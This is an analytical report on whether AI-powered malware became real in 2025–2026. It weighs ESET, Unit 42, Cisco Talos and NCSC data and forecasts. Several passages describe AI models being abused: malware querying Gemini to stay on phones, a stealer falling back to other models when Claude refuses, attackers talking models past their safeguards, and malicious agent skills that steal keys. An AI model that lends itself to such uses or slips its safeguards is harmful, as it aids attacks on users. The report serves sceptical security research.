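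| ecrime.ch, as cited by Juma | 7,826 | 50% |
| Comparitech | 7,419 | 32% |
| Searchlight Cyber | 7,458 | 30% |
| Ransomware.live | 7,902 | 29% |
| Bitsight | 6,883 | Nearly 20% |

The trackers' victim totals for 2025 are fairly close, but their growth rates are 50% and 29%, largely because their counts for 2024 differ. Ransomware.live listed 6,129 victims for that year, about 900 more than ecrime.ch.

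Of these trackers, Searchlight Cyber drew the clearest link to AI. It identified 73 new groups in 2025 and said AI had helped new groups get started. That explanation is plausible, but criminals also form new groups when police action or a feud breaks up an old one, and both were common in 2025.

### Who is missing from the leak sites

Leak sites leave out victims who paid, as Juma mentioned in February, and attacks that a gang chose not to advertise. ESET noticed that a group called Warlock listed few victims, even though ESET's own telemetry showed an alarming number of attacks for a newcomer. According to Juma, organisations in Kenya often deal with ransomware quietly, which makes its extent hard to measure.

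The number of names can also rise without any increase in attacks. Suppose gangs attack 10,000 organisations in each of two years and name everyone who refuses to pay. If the share who pay falls from 40% to 30%, the list grows by 17%, from 6,000 names to 7,000. Sadayappan and colleagues think something like this may explain part of the record year, because other companies had reported falling payment rates.

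Leak sites also list names that do not belong in a count of ransomware attacks. Sadayappan and colleagues found that some gangs invented victims or reposted old claims. The third most active site in 2025 belonged to a gang that mostly stole data without using ransomware. Comparitech found confirmation from the victim for only 1,173 of the 7,419 attacks it counted. The rest may well be genuine, since companies have reasons not to disclose attacks, but the evidence for them comes from the gangs that claimed them.

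Ransomware detections by ESET's own products rose 13% from the first half of 2025 to the second. This doesn't contradict the 40% figure, because the periods differ and detections count attempted attacks, while leak sites list attacks that gangs say succeeded. Neither figure shows whether the attackers used AI.

### Why telemetry cannot separate out AI

A security product classifies a threat by what it is or does. It labels a phishing page as phishing whether a person or a chatbot wrote the text, and would normally label an AI-written password stealer as a password stealer. Even in South Africa, where phishing was the leading threat, ESET did not say how many of the phishing messages involved AI.

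ESET could have counted how many of the 64,000 blocked Nomani addresses led to pages with traces of AI-written code. The count would have been informative but imprecise, because scammers can delete the traces and many honest web developers now use AI too. It would also have measured only how common AI was, not how many scams would have failed or never started without it.

INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI was enabling 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa, in an assessment that draws on a survey of 36 countries. "Enabling" could cover anything from a translated email to a deepfake, and police often cannot know how a criminal prepared the crime they record. The figure is therefore better evidence that police forces regard AI as a widespread problem than that AI caused half of the crime.

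ESET's data have other limits, even for threats it can identify. Czechia, Japan, Slovakia, Spain and Poland had the most Nomani detections in 2025, but ESET warned that its uneven coverage may bias this ranking. Changes in the number or location of its customers could also distort growth rates, and ESET did not publish the detections per customer that would have let readers check for this.

Most of the charts show only trends, so a large percentage increase can describe a small threat. CloudEyE detections rose thirtyfold to just over 100,000, and detections of fake verification pages that trick people into running malicious commands fell from more than 1.6 million to fewer than 60,000. ESET reported an 87% increase for the contactless-payment malware but gave no total.

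New categories cause a related problem, because a company can detect more of something simply by starting to look for it. In a later release for Kenya, ESET reported a 145% rise in phishing with QR codes, but warned that the earlier period was incomplete and that the figure was "directional rather than precise". ESET had begun to track this kind of phishing separately only in September 2025. The December report has no such warning for Nomani, which ESET had been tracking since 2024.

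ESET's general statistics also exclude adware and potentially unwanted applications, a label for software that is a nuisance or a risk but not clearly malicious. The boundary isn't always clear, and two of the ten entries in the report's list of the most common malware are labelled as adware despite the exclusion. Nomani scammers try to exploit this ambiguity by adding legal disclaimers to their pages and telling security companies that the detections are mistakes.

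ESET's web page summarising the report ends by directing readers to the company's threat intelligence service. This commercial interest is a reason to read the headlines sceptically, but there is little sign that it distorted the underlying data. ESET published the 37% fall in Nomani detections and the collapse of Lumma Stealer, and it gave ordinary explanations for figures it could have attributed to AI.

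The most basic obstacle to a count is that it is hard to say which attacks are AI-powered, as ESET admitted in its AI chapter. ESET named only four programs that fit the narrow definition. If the definition included any scam with an AI-written sentence, the number could run to hundreds of thousands, but ESET had no way to count them.

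## Did AI-powered malware move "from theory to reality"?

Whether AI-powered malware moved "from theory to reality" depends on what counts as reality. Evidence from the second half of 2025 showed that somebody had used such malware on a victim, a stricter test than whether people can build it or whether samples exist outside their makers' laboratories. The evidence did not show that such malware was common or, harder still, that it achieved something ordinary malware does not.

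### The standard the 2025 evidence met

People could build AI-powered malware well before June 2025, when the period covered by ESET's report began. MalTerminal probably dates from before November 2023. So by the lowest standard, that someone had built such malware, the move came at least a year and a half earlier than ESET put it.

The second standard isn't much harder to meet. MalTerminal, PromptFlux and PromptLock all reached investigators who had no part in making them. But a sample can leave a laboratory without endangering anyone, and PromptLock, for example, got out because the NYU team uploaded it.

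Two of the programs on ESET's list meet the more serious test of having been used on victims. Google saw Russian state hackers using PromptSteal against Ukraine in June 2025, and QuietVault spread through the Nx packages in August. Both attacks fall within the six months ESET's report covers, and Google knew of no earlier live operation in which malware queried a language model. If "reality" means use in real attacks, ESET was right about both the change and its timing.

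The claim therefore depends on the two cases that ESET took from Google, not on its main example, PromptLock, which never attacked anyone.

ESET wrote of only a handful of AI-powered threats and did not claim that such malware was common. It had little evidence that AI did anything new in the two real attacks, since ordinary code did, or could have done, nearly all of the stealing.

### The critics' case

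In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the same evidence more boldly, writing that the new malware marked "a new operational phase of AI abuse". Ars Technica responded the same day with *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025), whose full headline adds that the programs "are easily detected". Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised Anthropic's account of the Claude espionage campaign, told the site that threat development was "painfully slow".

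The headline exaggerates, because Google had seen three of the five programs in real attacks, and QuietVault did a lot of damage, even if its AI component added little. "AI-developed" is also misleading, because Google selected the programs for their novel AI capabilities, regardless of who or what wrote the code.

Beaumont's complaint is fairer, and the dates support it. If MalTerminal existed by early November 2023, about 19 months passed before Google saw malware query a language model in a live operation. But slow progress doesn't contradict ESET, which claimed that AI-powered malware had arrived, not that it was improving quickly.

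Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, made a more technical argument in an April 2026 interview for Expel, the security company where he is principal threat researcher (Scholes, 2026, *AI malware*). He pointed out that malware has for decades rewritten its own code to avoid detection, and that criminals can already buy tools that do this very well. He saw no reason for them to adopt "a worse version of an existing technology just because it uses AI". He also doubted that producing malware faster would matter much, because attackers were already infecting millions of machines before they had AI.

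Hutchins also tried writing malware with AI, first as an expert and then as if he had no relevant knowledge. The programs he produced as a novice mostly didn't work. He found that an attacker of middling skill would tend to get very common techniques, which security products are best at detecting, because language models tend to give the most common answer. As an expert he could work a little faster, but he found no new technique or way around security software that he couldn't have found himself.

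The article does not name the models he used or say how many attempts he made, so his results are an experienced practitioner's impression rather than a measurement. Later evidence supports part of that impression. In August 2026, Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* used traces left behind by attackers to report that their existing skill largely determined what they could do with AI. Novices had limited success, but Talos found that advanced users had built "astonishing capabilities", which is much more than working a little faster.

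Later results have weakened Hutchins's broadest claim, that language models cannot truly reason and that this limits what they can do in an attack. By December 2026, models had taken over AISI's hardest simulated network and developed new techniques while doing so. His other objection to fully autonomous malware still holds, because somebody has to build the system that connects a model to its tools and targets.

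His argument that the techniques are old applies well to PromptFlux, which was meant to use Gemini to disguise itself, something criminals can already make malware do without Gemini. The argument is weaker for several programs reported in 2026 that use a model for purposes other than disguise.

### How 80% of ransomware became "AI-driven"

Beaumont and Hutchins had recently dealt with a much more inflated claim. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an MIT Sloan School of Management working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues dated 10 April 2025, was subtitled "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". Two of its four authors worked for the cybersecurity company Safe Security, which one of them had co-founded.

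The central finding was worded more narrowly than the subtitle. As quoted in Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, the paper attributed 80.83% of the ransomware events recorded in 2024 to "threat actors utilizing AI". This phrase describes the attackers rather than the attacks, so if a gang used a chatbot once to translate an email, such a count could include every attack the gang carried out that year.

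The claim became stronger as others repeated it. An MIT Sloan blog post said that 80% of ransomware attacks "now use artificial intelligence". *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025), published on the trade site SecureWorld, said that AI had powered more than 2,272 of 2,800 attacks and that attackers were deploying AI systems able to run a campaign on their own, from reconnaissance to extortion. Readers of that article would have thought autonomous ransomware was already the norm, three months before ESET described a handful of AI-powered threats of any kind.

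The evidence did not support even the narrower claim. Gooding (2025), in *Security community slams MIT-linked report claiming AI powers 80% of ransomware*, found that the paper cited advisories from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, none of which mentioned AI. Beaumont objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI, and said the description was untrue of the many groups he monitors. The paper also included Emotet, a malware operation that he said had not existed for years. Hutchins wrote that he burst out laughing at the paper's title.

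MIT Sloan then removed the paper from its website and said a revised version was coming, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. In the Expel interview, Hutchins said that a withdrawn paper, apparently this one, had even called WannaCry AI-powered. That attack took place more than five years before ChatGPT was released. Scholes adds that executives had already used the paper to justify spending on security.

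ESET's claim was much more careful than this, but both use a loose term such as "AI-driven," which lets readers imagine far more than the evidence shows.

### The reply that early cases show a direction

Google Threat Intelligence Group softened its position in its next report, in February 2026, writing that experimental AI techniques had not produced any "revolutionary paradigm shifts" in the threats it saw. It still regarded the new programs as "early indicators" of how attackers could use AI in future operations, and expected more such testing.

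ESET's Jiří Kropáč makes a similar argument to Hutchins. Infocom, a Greek technology site, quotes him as saying that attackers were mostly adapting established techniques to new platforms rather than relying on entirely new methods. He also said that PromptSpy, ESET's newest discovery, shows the potential for more flexible threats in future.

The two sides therefore disagree more about what the 2025 cases of AI-powered malware imply than about what the malware did. The critics judge each program by whether it works better than the malware that criminals already have. ESET and Google treat weak early versions as a warning, because attackers can improve the programs and connect them to better models.

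*The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) offers another reason to take weak programs seriously. It argues that most discussion of AI in cyberattacks is about speed and scale, with a person still in charge, and overlooks "effort displacement", in which attackers hand an entire phase of the work to a machine. A program like this can be useful to a criminal without doing anything new, because it can keep working unattended.

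But an early case is evidence of a trend only if later cases go further. MalTerminal could also have seemed like an early indicator in 2023, and nothing known came of it for a long time. Security companies' findings from 2026 are a better test than this argument.

### What Unit 42 counted

The most detailed study of prevalence is Unit 42's, published in August 2026. The team collected 405 different files from Palo Alto Networks' own analysis service, VirusTotal and published research, and found that 12 of them, or 3%, had appeared on the computers of the company's customers. A separate search of files that the company's products had forwarded for analysis found 15 to 20, or about 4%.

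Unit 42 concluded that AI-powered malware consists overwhelmingly of proof-of-concept code, security tests and researchers' submissions. It recognised many of these files because their settings pointed to the author's own machine, or because they had been uploaded only once, by a university or security company. Others came from organisations checking whether their defences would catch malware they had read about.

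The 12 files belonged to five families:

| Family | What it is | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec | Ransomware | Researchers think a language model wrote part of it |
| Recipe Lister | A fake recipe app that opens a way into the computer | Passed off as an AI application |
| Oyster | A similar way in, hidden in a fake Dropbox installer | AI-written code to deliver it, according to Unit 42 |
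| Rhadamanthys | A data stealer | Arrived through an AI-enabled chain of infection |
| Unnamed Windows component | Malware posing as part of a Chinese security product | Arrived alongside AI-themed lures |

FunkSec accounts for most of the 12. Unit 42 mentions seven variants in its text but lists eight samples, the number needed to reach 12. All the variants date from the first six days of January 2025, and Unit 42 takes that pace as a sign that AI helped with the programming.

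None of the five is known to query a model while running, so the study found no AI-powered malware in the narrow sense on customers' computers. The researchers used a far broader definition, which covered any file in which AI was part of the malware, its delivery or its branding. They even included programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency and whose only link to AI was having "ChatGPT" in their names. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* uses a stricter definition, under which the development or behaviour of the software must depend on generative AI. That would exclude the miners but could still include malware that never contacts a model.

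A more serious problem is that Unit 42's records from customers' computers end in June 2025, 14 months before it published the study. The collection seems to include PromptLock or something very like it, since Unit 42 describes AI-powered ransomware with a ransom address from bitcoin's first block, and PromptLock's address appeared to belong to bitcoin's creator. But the NYU team did not start work on PromptLock until late July 2025, so Unit 42 could not have found it in those records. Nor could it have found QuietVault, which did not exist yet either.

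The 3% is a share of the files that Unit 42 collected, not of attacks or computers, so it doesn't measure how common AI-related malware is. One of the 12, Recipe Lister, turned up at more than 50 organisations and set off 9,600 alerts. A collection with fewer laboratory samples would have given a higher percentage even if the number of attacks were the same.

Unit 42 also wrote that the other 97% "exist only" in places such as research collections and testing systems, but its data show only that they did not appear among one company's customers during the period it checked. The study is good evidence that the number of samples in a database greatly exaggerates the danger, but it can't show whether AI-powered malware became more common after ESET's report.

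### PromptSpy and one detection

In February 2026, ESET announced PromptSpy as the first known Android malware to use generative AI while running. Help Net Security's *PromptSpy* notes that it was ESET's second discovery of AI-powered malware, after PromptLock. As with PromptLock, the samples came from VirusTotal, where they were uploaded in January and February, according to CyberInsider's *PromptSpy Android malware abuses Google Gemini AI for persistence*.

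PromptSpy gives an attacker remote control of a phone. Computer Weekly's *PromptSpy Android malware may exploit Gemini AI* reports that it can take screenshots, record activity, capture lock-screen data and block attempts to uninstall it. The AI has a small role. PromptSpy sends Gemini a description of the screen, and Gemini works out which taps and swipes will pin the app in the phone's list of recent apps, which helps PromptSpy keep running.

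This is a better use of a model than PromptSteal's. Android malware usually finds buttons by fixed positions or labels, which often fail when the screen looks different. Malware that uses a model to interpret the screen does not need separate instructions for each layout. PromptSpy therefore comes closer to the fifth standard than the 2025 programs, although malware could stay on a phone long before it could query Gemini.

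In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that PromptSpy's AI component could do more than ESET had described. The program receives the goal for Gemini separately from its fixed instructions, so Google's analysts think its developers designed it for many kinds of action on a phone. Google did not describe an attack that used it this way. The company disabled the accounts and other assets behind PromptSpy and found no apps containing it on Google Play.

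ESET's figures suggest that PromptSpy barely spread. Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware*, an article on the H1 2026 threat report, reports one detection after the discovery. That detection may have come from a researcher testing a sample on a protected phone rather than from an attack on an ordinary user. However, ESET sees only its own customers' devices.

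### Do safeguards explain why it is rare?

Kropáč told Infocom that the safeguards built into language models are probably slowing the adoption of malware like PromptSpy. This is plausible because malware usually has only the prompts its author gave it, so it can't rephrase a refused request as a person could. Refusals stopped some of the AI searches in the s1ngularity attack.

Other evidence suggests that safeguards are a fairly weak obstacle. Cisco Talos found in August 2026 that they "did not provide much protection", because most attackers could persuade models to comply without sophisticated techniques. That finding concerns people using AI rather than malware that contains prompts, so it doesn't directly contradict Kropáč. But malware developers can also plan for refusals, or divide the work so that no single request looks harmful. Google's analysts thought a model would be unlikely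 to recognise HonestCue's request for code as malicious without knowing what the rest of the program did.

Hutchins and Anscombe give a simpler explanation, that criminals do well enough without AI-powered malware. Anscombe told Computer Weekly that basic internet scans continually turn up poorly secured remote-access systems, which give criminals more than enough opportunity. Both explanations may be true. If safeguards are the main obstacle, better open-weight models should make AI-powered malware more common, because attackers can remove their safeguards. Better models alone would change less if criminals don't need the malware.

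### Has the handful grown?

ESET's list of December 2025 had four AI-powered programs. Google, ESET and Cisco Talos described at least five more over the following year.

| Name | Reported | Role of the model | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCue | February 2026 | Gemini writes code that downloads and runs other malware | Probably one person or a small group, still testing |
| PromptSpy | February 2026 | Gemini finds the taps and swipes that keep the app running | One detection by ESET |
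| ClosedQuorum | September 2026 | Up to four models vote on the next action | None confirmed |
| NIK C2 | October 2026 | An OpenAI model answers prompts that the attacker sends through the victim's computer | A live server run by an attacker |
| Volta-Autodoxer | November 2026 | A model ranks the stolen data by value | Unclear |

The list has therefore more than doubled, but there is far less evidence of harm from the new programs than from PromptSteal and QuietVault. HonestCue hardly counts as growth in 2026, since Google first saw it in September 2025, during the period ESET's report covers.

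NIK C2 has the strongest evidence of real use. Raghuprasad (2026), in *NIK C2*, describes it as a system that controls infected computers and can steal passwords, record what the victim types and lock the screen for a ransom. Cisco Talos found an attacker's server running it and judged with moderate confidence that it was more than a proof of concept. Raghuprasad calls this "in the wild", but the server shows only that somebody had put the system into operation and does not identify a victim. NIK C2 also leaves most decisions to a person, who chooses what to ask the model.

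Volta-Autodoxer comes closer to Fetterman's idea of displaced effort. It first steals passwords, payment details and other data, as ordinary data stealers do. According to Help Net Security's *AI-powered infostealer picks out the most profitable parts of your stolen data* (2026), it then has a model estimate which of the victim's possessions would be easiest to turn into money. If Anthropic's Claude refuses, the program tries a model from Moonshot AI and then one from Google. If all of them fail, it sends the attacker the unsorted data, according to TechRadar's *This new Windows malware steals all your data*. The theft therefore doesn't depend on AI, though having a model sort the data could save a criminal hours of reading.

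Cisco Talos, which has the most useful recent count, had found nine documented families and roughly 20 unreported samples by September 2026. That count excludes other families it had confirmed but not yet published, according to Infobae. Even several times as many would be a tiny part of the malware in circulation.

The security company Arctic Wolf reported a much larger figure. It analysed 22,331 files and found signs in about 8% of them, or nearly 1,800, that the program could call a language model while running. The gap between the two counts is smaller than it looks, because one family can produce many files. Volta-Autodoxer, for example, seems to be designed so that each buyer gets a separate copy. Signs of a connection to a model also don't prove that the connection works. Arctic Wolf described most of the uses it saw as primitive, such as making up names or messages.

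Some of the growth in reported cases comes from looser labels. In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group used the term "AI-enabled malware" for CanFail and LongStream, two programs aimed at Ukrainian organisations. Their developers had used AI to pad the code with harmless-looking filler. LongStream, for example, checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. The attacks were real, but AI was used only to prepare them, so they are AI-assisted attacks in the sense used here.

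One specialist's experience also suggests that the change has been modest. Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, said in Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026) that in her current job she had not knowingly taken apart malware written entirely by AI. She works mainly on advertising fraud, so she may see less of it than others. Her example of one of the most interesting uses of AI in malware was PromptSteal, which was then more than a year old.

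AI-powered malware has therefore become more varied since ESET's report, and specialists find more of it when they search, but nobody has shown that it is common. The fifth standard is harder to judge because PromptSpy and Volta-Autodoxer use models for tasks that fixed code handles badly. There is no evidence yet, however, that either has made an attack succeed where ordinary malware would have failed.

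### Are ordinary criminals using it?

In his 2026 interview with Computer Weekly, Anscombe distinguished ordinary criminals from hackers who work for governments. The article reports that mainstream hackers were not yet using tools like PromptLock, but that ESET's researchers had begun to trace similar tactics to state-aligned groups. PromptSteal fits this description. QuietVault fits it less well, because no investigator tied the people behind it to a government, but one attack does not show that mainstream hackers had adopted such tools.

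The strongest later evidence against Anscombe's statement comes from products being offered to criminals. Volta-Autodoxer has blank slots for a buyer's account details, which suggests that its author intends to sell it to people with little skill. Fetterman linked the developer of ClosedQuorum to posts about payment card fraud on criminal forums. A third product, Dolphin X, was already on sale by subscription in July 2026. UT Austin RSOC's *The new infostealer sorts its victims for you* reports that the seller advertised 329 features, including an "AI behavioral profiler" that scores victims and emails the operator a ranked list each morning. The advertisement is weak evidence that the profiler works or even uses a language model.

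An offer of malware also doesn't show that anyone has used it in an attack. The Indian Express' *What is Volta-Autodoxer, new AI-enhanced malware profiling victims for hackers in seconds?* reports that it is unclear whether anyone has used that program yet.

In most of the real intrusions reported over the same months, attackers used AI themselves rather than having their malware call a model. In June 2026, an attacker logged in to a company's network with stolen credentials and ran a script to map it. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) reports that a model had evidently written the script, titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", but the script did not contact a model itself. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10147* describes a Chinese-speaking group that used AI to refine its attacks and automate work on servers it had broken into,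 in countries including Brazil, Canada and Vietnam. This use of AI was much more capable than anything in PromptSteal, and it did not require putting a model's instructions inside the malware.

Anscombe's statement was therefore still true in early December 2026 of malware that queries a model, though not of criminals' use of AI in general. It would no longer be true if investigators found that buyers of a product like Volta-Autodoxer regularly used it on victims.

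## Will AI make cyber threats more frequent and more intense?

In early 2026, news coverage of ESET carried a warning that AI would make cyber threats more frequent and more intense within two years. The warning came from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security. ESET repeated it in a December 2025 analysis separate from the H2 2025 Threat Report, which does not contain that wording. The Japanese publisher ITmedia cited the analysis when it reported the warning on its trade site @IT on 3 February 2026, a day before ESET's presentation to the African press.

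### From a British assessment to a Japanese trade site

The analysis, ESET's *How AI is changing cyber attacks*, is an advice article for home users and businesses that also advertises the company's products. It quotes the warning and credits the NCSC. ITmedia credits the agency too, but its opening summary presents the warning as ESET's own. ITmedia also misreported another NCSC forecast. The agency predicted that the most significant development would be the use of AI to find and exploit software flaws, but ITmedia wrote that the significant progress would come from measures against this.

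The NCSC published the original assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, on 7 May 2025. It judged that AI would "almost certainly" keep making parts of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient, "leading to an increase in frequency and intensity of cyber threats".

Others dropped some of the caution when they repeated the assessment. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented it, said that AI "is going to increase" both the frequency and intensity of cyber threats, according to Tech Monitor. ESET kept "almost certainly" but described the forecast as covering "the next two years". Counted from December 2025, that period ends in late 2027, seven months later than if counted from the assessment's original publication.

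### How sure the NCSC was

The NCSC's analysts use a fixed scale of terms, from "remote chance" to "almost certain", each of which stands for a range of probabilities. The table lists the main judgements in the NCSC assessment, all for the period to 2027.

| NCSC's term | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | AI makes parts of intrusions more effective, so threats become more frequent and intense |
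| Almost certain | The time between the disclosure of a software flaw and attacks on it gets shorter |
| Highly likely | AI increases the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods, rather than creating new kinds of attack |
| Highly likely | The most significant development is AI's help in finding and exploiting flaws |
| Realistic possibility | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay the same |
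| Unlikely | Advanced attacks become fully automated from beginning to end |
| Remote chance | Everybody has access to AI for cyber defence |

The agency's main reason was that AI could help attackers exploit publicly known flaws more quickly. When a software maker discloses a flaw and releases a fix, attackers can study the flaw and write code to exploit it on systems that haven't been updated. By May 2025 this took them only days. Working faster would let them reach more systems before the owners install the fix. The NCSC also expected skilled criminals to sell AI tools as a service, which would improve novices' abilities "from a low base", and said organisations were creating new targets by connecting AI systems to their data and equipment.

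The assessment draws partly on classified information and contains no figures, so outsiders can't check how the analysts reached their conclusions. The headline forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because the NCSC did not specify which attacks it would count or how large an increase it expected, and attacks could have become more frequent without AI. The narrower judgements are easier to test, especially the one about new kinds of attack.

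The forecast about full automation now looks the least accurate, at least as a guide to what AI can do. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated network by themselves. But the forecast was about real attacks, and in the best-documented real campaign, which was run through Claude, people still chose the targets and approved the main steps.

### ESET's specialists expected different things

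In ESET's H2 2025 Threat Report, Anton Cherepanov, who discovered PromptLock, wrote that AI had eliminated the need for teams of skilled developers, and that a well-configured model "is now sufficient to create complex, self-adapting malware". In the same report, Juraj Jánošík, who heads ESET's work on AI, expected direct use of AI for generating malware and scripts to remain "limited and specific". He thought the main change would come in social engineering, which is deceiving people into giving attackers money, information or access.

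At the February presentation, Allan Juma predicted "an increase in the use of AI in generating malware and scripts", according to Gibson. Jánošík used almost the same phrase in a forecast that seems to conflict with Juma's, but both could be right if the use of AI grows and still stays small. An audience that heard only Juma, though, would not have come away expecting it to stay small. Juma also expected more deepfakes and more convincing AI-written emails.

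Cherepanov's and Jánošík's claims are harder to reconcile. If a model were enough to create complex malware, criminals would have an obvious reason to use one widely. Jánošík could still be right if criminals already have all the malware they need, which is roughly Anscombe's explanation for why AI-powered malware is rare.

None of the three forecasts included a number or a firm deadline. The table shows what would count for and against each one, and where each forecast stood in early December 2026.

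| Forecast | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherepanov: a model is enough to create complex malware | Unskilled people make malware that works on defended computers | Novices keep failing even with good models | Doubtful for novices, more plausible for experts |
| Jánošík: AI's use for malware stays limited | AI-written code remains unusual in new malware | AI-written code becomes routine | Probably too cautious |
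| Jánošík: the main change is in deception | AI scams succeed more often or cost less to run | AI scams do no better than others | Plausible but not measured |
| Juma: more AI-generated malware | The same searches find more of it each year | The same searches find no more | Supported, without a consistent count |
| Juma: more deepfakes | A consistent count of deepfake scams rises | The count stays level or falls | No suitable count from ESET |

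PromptLock is a poor example for Cherepanov's claim that a model is enough by itself, because trained researchers built it. Cisco Talos found that novices had limited success with AI while experts achieved a great deal, which also counts against the claim.

ESET's later work counts against the first half of Jánošík's forecast. ESET wrote in its H1 2026 report that using language models to help develop malware "is not unusual anymore". It also saw signs of AI-written code in some tools that ransomware gangs use to switch off security software, including ones linked to the Warlock gang. But if "direct use" means malware that queries a model while running, "limited" was a good description, since ESET had detected PromptSpy only once.

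Lukáš Štefanko, a malware researcher at ESET, offered a reason for the difference. A criminal who uses AI to write malware generally needs to get usable code from the model only once. Malware that depends on a model needs a usable response every time it runs, and it can stop working when the developer updates the model. Štefanko expected criminals to become more interested in programs that carry little harmful code and download the rest to suit each device. He also mentioned tools that use AI to get past security products.

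The deepfake forecast is the hardest to test because ESET's H1 2026 report has no chapter on Nomani or chart of deepfakes. At the February presentation, Juma also discussed what might happen if business email compromise, in which fraudsters pose as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment, moved to video. This had already happened at least once, according to ESET's December article, when a finance worker paid out $25.6 million after a conference call with a deepfaked chief financial officer.

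### ESET's figures for early 2026

ESET's products detected 13% fewer threats in H1 2026 than in H2 2025. Detections of data-stealing malware fell 26% and those of Android threats fell 15%, while ransomware detections rose 7% and detections of macOS threats rose 38%. Detections of malicious email and spam both fell, although AI-written email is one of the most common examples of the AI threat.

These declines don't refute the NCSC, because they cover only ESET's customers over a single half-year. Blocks of harmful web addresses also rose by at least 32% on both of ESET's measures. If a product blocks a page before it can deliver malware, there may be no malware left to detect. Still, ESET's total doesn't support the idea that attacks of every kind are increasing.

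The most striking increase was for ClickFix, a trick in which a web page shows a fake error or security check and offers a "fix" that makes the victim run a harmful command. Detections rose 108%, but only after falling from more than 1.6 million in H1 2025 to fewer than 60,000 in H2 2025. The increase therefore brought them to fewer than 125,000, under 8% of the earlier peak. ESET acknowledged that the level was still lower than during that first wave, but cautioned that other detection names cover later stages of these attacks, so the real total is probably higher.

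Some of the new versions use AI as bait. In one that ESET calls AI-fix, attackers publish false troubleshooting instructions on pages hosted by Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft, so that people believe a trusted assistant wrote them. A person could write these instructions just as easily without AI. Another version, CrashFix, didn't need AI either. It came in a fake ad blocker that waited an hour before showing an error, so that victims were less likely to connect the two.

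Phishing that hides the harmful link in a QR code reached a record in April 2026, but ESET had counted it separately only since September 2025, so the comparison covers only nine months. This type of phishing averaged about 100,000 detections a month in H1 2026 and appeared in about 11% of the phishing emails ESET detected. ESET also cites Microsoft, which reported a 146% increase over one quarter. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q2 2026* (2026) describes a campaign, still running in late June, that sent automatically generated PDFs with QR codes tailored to each victim.

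The method has advantages unrelated to AI. Email filters that scan text can miss a link inside an image, and the victim opens the link on a phone, which may lack the protection of an office computer. Automatic tailoring doesn't prove that AI was involved, because ordinary software can also insert a name and a company logo into a template.

### Malicious add-ons as a count and as a rate

ESET's H1 2026 report also covers a newer target, AI agents. These systems carry out tasks for a user, such as sending emails or making purchases. People can extend them with "skills", small add-ons that contain instructions and sometimes code. A malicious skill can make an agent steal passwords or install malware.

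Between March and May 2026, the number of skills ESET blocked as malicious rose fivefold, from about 600 to over 3,000, but the number it had scanned rose fifteenfold, from 60,000 to almost 900,000. The malicious share therefore fell from about 1% to about 0.33%. The share ESET considered suspicious fell more steeply, from about 17% to about 3%.

The fivefold increase in malicious skills matters to anyone who has to find and remove them. The rate is more relevant to users, and a skill picked at random in May was only a third as likely to be one that ESET had blocked. Neither figure shows how many people were harmed, because users don't pick skills at random, and one popular malicious skill could do more damage than many that few people install. ESET wrote in *The SMB cybersecurity squeeze*, published in September 2026, that the number of installations worldwide is "anyone's guess".

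Even the fall in the rate may not be real. ESET might have started with repositories that had unusually many malicious skills, or taken longer to recognise the malicious ones among those it added later. It also counted some skills as malicious because of the harm they made possible. For example, it blocked a skill that offered to evaluate videos using the user's Gemini key. The skill looked legitimate, but its authors could later have changed the instructions to send the key to themselves.

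*Agentic AI arms cyber attackers to up their game* (Tredger, 2026) reports that Anscombe said at the August 2026 presentation for Africa that 84% of the analysed skills run commands without the user starting them. Based on the written report, this figure seems to cover only the skills that ESET examined more closely after separating out those that appeared harmless, rather than all 900,000.

The skills are good evidence for the NCSC's judgement that the spread of AI systems gives attackers more targets, but they are not evidence that AI makes attackers more effective.

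### Little change in Africa

Phishing's share of the threats ESET detected in Africa changed little between H2 2025 and H1 2026. It fell from 45.7% to 45.4% in South Africa and from 32.5% to 29.9% across the continent. The number of phishing attacks could still have risen, but if AI was making phishing more attractive to criminals than other methods, the effect was too small to show in these shares.

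Anscombe said South Africa's share was high because there was "more to monetise" there and because a comparatively wealthy, mostly English-speaking market was an efficient target.

Tredger also reports that SnakeStealer, a program for stealing passwords, accounted for 10.7% of data-stealer detections in South Africa. Its developers rent it out with a dashboard and data storage, so people who couldn't write it themselves can use it. Juma and Anscombe warned in February that AI would let low-skilled attackers do more, but these attackers can already do more by renting malware, so a rise in attacks by unskilled people would be weak evidence of AI's influence.

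### Official British figures point in different directions

The NCSC issued the warning, so its own incident counts are an obvious place to look for the increase. The agency calls the most serious cases "nationally significant". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* (2025) gives the counts up to August 2025, and ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) gives those for the following year.

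| | September 2024 to August 2025 | September 2025 to August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 | +6% |
| Incidents that needed the NCSC's support | 429 | 337 | −21% |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 | −61% |

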